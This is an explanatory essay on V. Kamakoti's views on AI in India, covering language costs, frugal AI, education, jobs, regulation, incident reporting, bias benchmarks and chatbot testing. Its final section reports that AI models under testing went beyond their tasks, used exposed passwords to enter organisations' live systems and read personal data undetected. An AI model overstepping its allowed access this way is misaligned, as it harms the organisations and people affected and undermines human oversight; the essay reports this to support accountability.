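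Suppose a school's pupils ask 20,000 questions a day, each using 400 tokens in English, and the AI company charges Rs 100 per million tokens. The school pays Rs 800 a day. If the same questions take five times as many tokens in an Indian language, it pays Rs 4,000. The model also takes longer to answer, and only a fifth as much of a textbook fits into its working memory. A tokeniser trained on Indian text would remove much of this disadvantage, which is a practical reason to build Indian models.

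### Frugal AI and the need for large models

*Frugal AI* means AI designed to give the most public benefit for the least computing power, energy and money. CeRAI and IIT Madras's data science school proposed it as a national approach in a white paper, *A Frugal AI Framework for India*. According to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot 'Frugal AI' Model For India* (2026), the researchers want India to rely less on large models and develop smaller, specialised, multilingual ones. The newspaper reported on 19 November that Kamakoti had released the paper at a conference on AI governance. He had spoken at a conference of that name by 22 October, so he may have released it earlier.

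Releasing the paper doesn't make Kamakoti its author, but he does share its aim. Outside the October conference, he said that India needed to develop affordable AI, according to a Hindi report in Jagran (2026). The idea is also found outside India. The four principles of the Frugal AI Hub at Cambridge Judge Business School are economy of resources, sustainability, wider access and growth without huge infrastructure.

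World Bank economist Vincent Belinga gave India similar advice in webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). He recommended spreading existing applications through the economy and investing only selectively in frontier models, the most capable ones.

Small models can't do everything. A 1.2-billion-parameter model can transcribe speech well because transcription is a narrow task. Finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software is much harder, and a defender with a small model would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a large one. In an October 2026 study of jobs, reported in Prokerala's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026), CeRAI's own researchers found that some employers adopt AI for capabilities that only frontier models have. They recommended investment to make such models more affordable.

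One compromise is to use a small model for routine queries and a large one for the rest. Suppose a query costs Rs 1 on the small model and Rs 20 on the large one. Sending all 1,000 queries to the large model costs Rs 20,000. If the small model can handle 950 of them, the total falls to 950 + (50 × 20) = Rs 1,950, less than a tenth. But if the large model is foreign, India still depends on another country for the 50 queries the small model can't handle.

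The government is paying for large models as well. BharatGen has a trillion-parameter target, and the IndiaAI Mission supported the Chariot-1 family of multilingual models, launched in November 2026 and covered in Free Press Journal's *India Unveils Home-Grown Chariot-1 AI Models*. Kamakoti has backed both BharatGen and frugal AI but hasn't said publicly how he would divide the money between them.

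The mission also gives start-ups and researchers subsidised access to accelerators, more than 38,000 of them by the government's count in late 2025. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, designed most of these chips, and India made none of them, so the country remains exposed to foreign export controls. Frugal AI reduces that exposure, since a developer who needs fewer chips loses less when a government restricts them.

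### What India should teach

Kamakoti wants India to do for education what it did for payments with UPI, its instant payment system. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said the country was preparing a blueprint for AI in student learning, research and the mentoring of teachers (Outlook Business, *India to Unveil AI-in-Education Blueprint, Says V. Kamakoti*). He wants AI to work alongside teachers, adapt lessons to each pupil and help parents recognise their children's talents. He particularly stressed learning in one's mother tongue.

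Bodhan's first products show what this could look like. DT Next describes a TutorBot for pupils in classes 6 to 12 that uses textbooks to explain topics and set practice questions, by text or voice, in 22 languages. A second bot drafts lesson plans and worksheets, which the teacher can edit or throw away. The launch reports give no data on whether pupils learn more.

He has also tied AI to a national target for the gross enrolment ratio, which is the number of students in higher education relative to the college-age population. In a 2024 Deccan Herald interview with Sivapriyan, Kamakoti put the ratio at about 27 per cent, against a target of 50 per cent by 2035. If the age group stayed the same size, India would need about 85 per cent more students to reach the target. Chatbots can help people qualify for college, but they don't increase the number of places available.

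IIT Madras's online degrees create places for more students. Kamakoti told Sivapriyan that 35,000 students had enrolled in two of them, data science and electronic systems. Applicants take a qualifying test instead of the IITs' very hard entrance exam, and students can leave at several stages with a credential. By Kamakoti's figures, all the IITs together produce 19,000 of India's 1.5 million engineering graduates each year. The online programmes are probably his most convincing achievement in AI education, although enrolment figures don't show how many students finish or what jobs they get. He has since announced plans for 500 videos about uses of AI for the general public, to be made with the media company Better India.

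His largest demand is for money. He told Outlook Business that the education budget must double every three years if India wants its leading institutions to grow. That means growth of 26 per cent a year, which would make the budget eight times its present size after nine years. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year in rupee terms, it would be about 2.4 times as large by then, so education's share of it would more than triple. That could work as a short catch-up plan but not as a permanent rule, and he gave no end date. He supported the demand with a narrow example, saying that a Rs 1,000 crore grant for laboratory equipment brings Rs 200 crore in maintenance costs over the next five years. This is a good argument for funding maintenance, but not for doubling the whole education budget, which also covers village schools.

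### Will AI take jobs?

In 2018 Kamakoti said that AI would raise productivity in labour-intensive sectors such as farming without taking jobs. A farmer might drive an intelligent tractor, and software could predict crop infections. He said the number of workers would stay the same, though he also predicted that AI would create more jobs. His task force described itself as "sanguine" about employment. It cited studies to argue that AI would probably create more jobs than it destroyed, but Reddy noted that it also called for quantitative research specific to India.

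His two farming examples affect jobs differently. Predicting an infection saves crops that somebody still has to harvest, so it could increase the demand for labour. A better tractor lets one person do more, so it preserves jobs only if sales grow at least as fast as output per worker. If output per worker rises by 20 per cent and sales rise by only 5 per cent, the farm needs 1.05 ÷ 1.20 = 87.5 per cent of its former workforce, a loss of one job in eight.

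He was still confident in 2024, when Sivapriyan asked him whether AI would replace humans. He said "No, not at all", because it can't express emotions, and told people to improve their skills and not worry. But he accepted that AI could do "well-settled" tasks with established protocols. Many junior office jobs consist of such tasks, and a company can automate them with AI that can't express emotions.

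The overall figures so far are not alarming. The World Bank found that AI had already affected 4 per cent of jobs in India, a smaller share than in rich countries, according to a Malayalam report in Mathrubhumi (2026). A Great Lakes Institute study, covered in Pudhari News' *AI Impact on Jobs*, counted 197 million Indian jobs made up of routine work that AI might later automate. Neither figure measures job losses.

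Individual layoffs are hard to interpret. TCS, the IT company represented on Kamakoti's task force, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or about 2 per cent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the cause.

In CeRAI's October 2026 white paper on jobs, the researchers argue that AI usually automates a group of tasks within a job, and that looking at whole professions hides this, as Hindustan Times' *AI may automate specific tasks, not entire jobs* (2026) reported. They separate jobs in which AI does most of the skilled work and a person mainly checks it from jobs in which the person remains in charge and uses AI as a tool. Their examples come from call centres and other outsourced services, manufacturing, small firms, sanitation, finance, law and software. They found that employers had to redesign every job in the sample.

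That list does not include farming, so the paper does not directly test Kamakoti's 2018 claim. The researchers also present their categories as hypotheses for later fieldwork. One of their main recommendations is more research on the Indian labour market, which Kamakoti's task force had requested eight years earlier.

Kamakoti promoted the study, but there is no sign that he wrote it. Jagran reported on 22 October that he had announced a forthcoming IIT Madras white paper on AI and jobs, which would identify the sectors at risk and suggest retraining. CeRAI's paper appeared within days and is almost certainly the one he meant. Prokerala attributes the paper's findings to the centre's researchers and doesn't mention him.

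The paper is more pessimistic about young workers than Kamakoti has been. Early-career hiring is especially at risk, according to Deshmukh (2026), who summarised The Hindu's coverage in Japanese. Junior staff learn judgement by resetting passwords, checking simple contracts and writing routine code, and AI can now do all three. webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026) adds that this could change junior roles even where the jobs remain. Retraining, Kamakoti's usual answer, won't be enough if nobody hires the graduates afterwards. The researchers suggest that juniors could supervise AI and correct its mistakes, but they don't know whether companies will redesign the work this way or hire fewer people.

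## How does he think AI should be regulated?

Kamakoti favours light regulation. At a conference at IIT Madras in October 2025, he spoke of drawing a "thin line" with "certain regulations that will not kill the technology but prevent its misuse" (IIT Madras, 2025). People disagree mainly about where to draw that line. He has mostly asked questions about this, and his colleagues at CeRAI have proposed most of the answers.

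A month after becoming Director in 2022, Kamakoti asked who is responsible "if something goes wrong with respect to AI" (The Indian Express, *Responsible AI, hyper-automation, integrating humanities with tech top priority*, 2022). The 2018 task force had left the question of liability open. He also asked how to make sure a system isn't biased, and named responsible AI as a major focus for the institute.

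At the October conference, Kamakoti said that change would be constant and that accommodating it would be the biggest challenge for governance. This is a good reason to write rules about results instead of particular technologies. A law requiring a hospital to explain why it refused a treatment will still make sense when the hospital replaces its software, but a law that applies only to models above a certain size may be out of date within a year.

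Kamakoti singled out healthcare and justice as fields where AI would affect critical decisions. Two months later, at a second conference, he said people were already asking AI for suggestions about health and education, and had been using it for decisions "before we even define the word 'co-pilot'" (IIT Madras published his remarks). That makes regulation harder, because rules for hospitals won't protect a patient who asks a general chatbot at home. DT Next's *IIT-M concludes 2-day conclave to thrust Global South to forefront* quoted him calling safe and trusted systems "no longer optional".

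Kamakoti also said that bias is "not just a mathematical problem", and that the humanities would have to help define what is good. A simple example supports him. Suppose 100 people from each of two castes apply for a loan, and 80 of the first group and 60 of the second would repay it. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people. Its decisions would be equally accurate for both groups, but it would turn away twice as many people from the second. If it approved 70 from each group instead, it would refuse ten people from the first who would have repaid and accept ten from the second who wouldn't. Mathematics can show the effects of each policy but not which is fair, especially if past discrimination explains the difference in repayment.

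In June 2026 Kamakoti told a New Delhi summit that "ethics, accountability and sustainability" must guide AI development. Sanjeev Sanyal, an economic adviser to the prime minister, was more specific in the same session. ANI reported in *India’s AI Strategy* (2026) that he wanted to regulate AI the way financial markets treat unpredictable systems, with identifiable people bearing the consequences of failure. This partly answers Kamakoti's question from 2022, but lawmakers would still have to divide the liability between, for example, a hospital and its software supplier.

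### Should someone certify educational chatbots?

Kamakoti raised his most specific idea about regulation in October 2025. He said he would like to teach children "Indian pedagogy and Indian Point of View", then asked how to certify a chatbot for education and whether there should be a "Censor board" to decide what should and shouldn't be fed in. He called this an interesting question but did not say that India should have such a board.

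India's film certification board, popularly called the "censor board", examines films before cinemas can show them. A film is the same at every screening, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and its developer can change the model overnight. A certificate could therefore cover only one version of a chatbot, under the test conditions. Checking the training data wouldn't be enough either, because a model trained entirely on approved textbooks can still give a wrong answer, and pupils can type whatever they like.

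Deciding who should set the standard is also hard. Most parents would agree that a maths tutor should get fractions right and that no tutor should encourage self-harm, but they would disagree much more about an "Indian point of view" on caste or religion. A central board, a state government and a group of Dalit parents might each want a different answer, and a board that could withhold certificates could impose its own.

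Two civil-society groups, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, worry about the government's power over AI content. In a report described in Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance* (2026), they warned of increased potential for censorship and pointed to a rule giving platforms three hours to disable access to "unlawful" synthetic content.

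It would be safer to limit compulsory certification to accuracy, privacy and child safety, publish the tests, and leave questions of viewpoint to schools. IIT Madras should not be the only judge, because it incubated Bodhan AI, which makes tutoring bots, and its researchers build tools for testing chatbots.

### The Centre for Responsible AI

CeRAI is a "virtual interdisciplinary research centre" in the institute's Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, according to DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI’s role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit*. Balaraman Ravindran heads both the centre and the school. In The Times of India's *Local relevance will give us global recognition* (2024), Kamakoti said that the institute had started a department of AI and data science, with responsible AI as a major division, and had raised around Rs 10 crore. He did not say how much of this was for responsible AI.

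Kamakoti's backing has been to make the subject a priority, speak at the centre's conferences and launch its work. In October 2025 he and Ravindran launched reports and tools that CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* credits to other people. In 2026 he also released the centre's frugal AI paper.

The two 2025 conferences helped prepare for the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which followed summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The government saw the summit as a chance to build consensus between European, American and Chinese approaches to AI governance, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026). Ravindran chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, and Kamakoti publicly thanked the IT ministry for choosing him. Kamakoti's reported remarks at the summit were about education.

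One of the centre's October reports, by Omir Kumar and Krishnan Narayanan, shows why accountability can be difficult in practice. They interviewed gig workers in India and found that software allocated the workers' jobs and managed their performance, but the workers believed a human was making the decisions. It is hard to challenge an automated decision without knowing it was automated.

### A national system for reporting AI incidents

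India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, collects reports of cyberattacks, but an AI system can harm people without anyone attacking it. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposes a national database of AI incidents under an independent ombudsman. The 2018 task force also wanted an ombudsman, but for complaints about data.

The database would be federated. Regional and sector bodies would keep their own records, and the national office could search and combine them. Developers and operators of high-risk systems would have to report incidents, while those with lower-risk systems could choose to. Citizens, journalists and whistleblowers could also report incidents.

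Raju and Ravindran mention face recognition for elderly pensioners in rural areas as a case that needs special care. The table shows how their six steps would apply to a hypothetical failure of such a system.

| Step | What would happen | Pension example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Software searches news and court filings, and people notice harm themselves | A village volunteer sees the camera reject several older women |
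| Reporting | Someone fills in an online form or uses an app such as WhatsApp, in a regional language | She sends a report in Tamil |
| Assessment | An analyst checks the report and rates its severity and impact; an editor removes personal details | The analyst finds similar complaints in two other districts |
| Publication and notification | The incident appears in the database, and the operator and its regulator receive a note | The pension department learns of the problem |
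| Response | The operator publishes an alert and reports what it has done | Staff accept another proof of identity while engineers fix the system |
| Resolution | The incident team reviews the response and decides whether to close the case | The team closes the case and can reopen it if the failures return |

A report could enter the assessment without outside proof. That matters for the volunteer, who can't access the camera's records. But it would also let in false reports, so the analysts would need operators to share their logs.

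The plan has several gaps. India has no official classification of AI systems by risk, as Raju and Ravindran acknowledge, so nobody can yet say which companies would have to report. They leave most deadlines as placeholders, such as "N" days, but suggest borrowing from existing law, including the 72-hour limit for reporting a breach of personal data. Their severity scale is most precise for deaths, and there is no similar scale yet for a lost pension. An incident that kills 1 to 99 people is "severe", and one that kills 100 to a million is "catastrophic".

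They would also remove the names of the organisations responsible from the public database, to encourage them to be candid. A state government choosing a face-recognition supplier could not then use the database to find out whose product had failed. The alerts on operators' own websites would partly solve this, but the buyer would have to know where to look.

Experts they consulted recommended starting with a database that only records incidents, and adding monitoring and regulatory powers later. Sector regulators could fine a company or order it to withdraw a system, but some sectors have no regulator.

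### What a pair of sentences can show about bias

IndiCASA is a collection of 2,575 sentences for measuring bias about caste, gender, religion, disability and socioeconomic status. Santhosh, Govind and colleagues (2025), in *IndiCASA*, used three language models to generate variations on existing examples. Language experts and social scientists then checked them. The collection has 1,390 sentences that express a stereotype and 1,185 that reverse one. For example:

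- Stereotype: "The Dalit family lived in a small, cramped hut."
- Reversal: "The Dalit family lived in a luxurious mansion."

The researchers test a language model by having it fill the gap in a sentence such as "___ family lived in a luxurious mansion". "Brahmin", a high caste, would fit the stereotype, while "Dalit", a member of a caste historically treated as untouchable, would reverse it.

A second program, called an encoder, sorts the answers. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers and checks whether that list is closer to that of a known stereotype or a known reversal. Ordinary encoders do this badly because a stereotype and its reversal share most of their words, so Santhosh and colleagues used IndiCASA to train a better one. The sentences with gaps came from an older Indian collection, IndiBias.

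The score depends on the share of completed sentences that express a stereotype, *s*, and the share that reverse one, *a*:

bias score = 100 × (|0.5 − s| + |0.5 − a|)

If 60 out of 100 completions are stereotypes, the score is 100 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 20. The score is zero when half the completions are stereotypes.

Santhosh and colleagues tested seven small open-weight models, and all of them leaned towards stereotypes overall. Five did worst on disability. The exact scores are less reliable because the paper gives two conflicting sets. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, for example, has a disability score of 50 in the results table but about 35 in the discussion. The encoder was worst at separating the sentences about religion, so the generally low scores for religious bias may partly reflect a weaker test.

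The 50:50 target is a value judgement of the kind that Kamakoti wanted the humanities to examine. A model writing about rural poverty might justifiably put more Dalit families in huts than in mansions. The score also ignores direction, so a model with 45 per cent stereotypes scores the same as one with 55 per cent. Most importantly, filling gaps is different from making decisions, so a model could score zero and still recommend refusing loans to people from Dalit neighbourhoods.

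AI4Bharat's larger benchmark, *FairI Tales* (2025), comes closer to such decisions because it also tests the models' judgements. It has more than 20,000 scenario templates covering caste, religion, region and tribe. The researchers tested 14 popular models and found bias against marginalised groups.

### Testing a chatbot automatically

CeRAI's evaluation tool, built by Sudarsun Santhiappan and his team, could help with the certification that Kamakoti asked about. It connects to a chatbot, simulates a user, scores the answers and produces a report. The October 2025 version has seven test plans, 48 metrics and more than 400 test cases in several Indian languages, covering areas including accuracy, robustness and fairness. Such a tool could test an AI tutor's robustness, for example, by asking a question about fractions in correct Tamil, asking it again with spelling mistakes, and comparing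 the answers.

Four hundred cases are enough to find common faults but not to certify a chatbot for schools. If the cases were a random sample of pupils' questions and a chatbot passed all 400, a certifier could be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 0.75 per cent of the time (3 ÷ 400). A school whose pupils ask 20,000 questions a day could still get up to about 150 bad answers daily. The 48 metrics would also have only about eight cases each if the cases were divided evenly. A certifier would need many more cases, and would have to keep some secret so that developers couldn't train their chatbots to pass.

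### The national guidelines and their critics

Ravindran also headed the committee that wrote the India AI Governance Guidelines, according to the Hindustan Times report *AI regulatory roadmap unveiled* (Sharma, 2025). The committee submitted them to the IT ministry in November 2025. The guidelines' approach is close to the "thin line" Kamakoti had described a month earlier, but there is no evidence that he helped write them.

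One of the committee's seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee wants the government to rely mainly on existing laws, amend them where there are gaps, and encourage companies to adopt voluntary standards. It also advises regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they are necessary, according to the Press Information Bureau's summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). A certification board for educational chatbots would have to qualify as an exception. Its supporters could point out that the committee names children among the groups most exposed to harm.

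The committee also recommended a national, federated system for reporting incidents, similar to the one Ravindran and Raju had proposed a month earlier. The idea did not come only from CeRAI, since an earlier government report had called for an incident database in January 2025. The government's Principal Scientific Adviser included such a database in his plans a year later, according to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026).

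Critics say the safeguards are weak. DT Next's *A roadmap to balance AI progress with accountability* reports that no dedicated authority would have the power to investigate incidents, and that voluntary commitments often fail to prevent harm unless someone audits them. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026) adds that India has no binding risk categories and no clear right to challenge a fully automated decision. The data protection law also lets the central government exempt its own agencies from many duties. Hickok and colleagues made similar complaints about the 2018 task force.

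The critics' case is strongest in healthcare and justice, the fields Kamakoti singled out, because a patient or defendant cannot enforce a voluntary code. The committee recommended compulsory complaints procedures, liability in proportion to risk, and human oversight in sensitive sectors, but nobody can rely on these until legislators or regulators act.

The committee wanted that oversight partly to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems. Kamakoti did not address that risk in his published remarks at the 2025 conferences.

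### Ravindran's case for compulsory checks

By autumn 2026 Ravindran was asking for firmer rules. In September he and Jayat Joshi called for independent checks on AI systems, tiered access and mandatory incident reporting, and they repeated the call a month later. Tiered access usually means that a company offers its most capable models only to users it has vetted. Ravindran had already proposed mandatory reporting for high-risk systems in 2025, but the case for it had since become more urgent.

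In October 2026 CERT-In announced that AI companies had told it about models reaching the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. Ravindran and Joshi (2026) recount in *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* that the models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data. The models had used passwords and other credentials the organisations had left exposed. None of the organisations appeared to have noticed, and CERT-In learned of every case from the companies that made the models.

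Ravindran and Joshi argue that India can't base its security on the good faith of those companies. The cases also show that public reporting isn't enough, because victims can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed. A legal duty to disclose would put more pressure on the developer, but the developer would still have to detect the incident and report it honestly. Independent evaluators with access to the developer's logs could check both. Indian organisations would still need to secure their own passwords, because an attacker could use the same ones.
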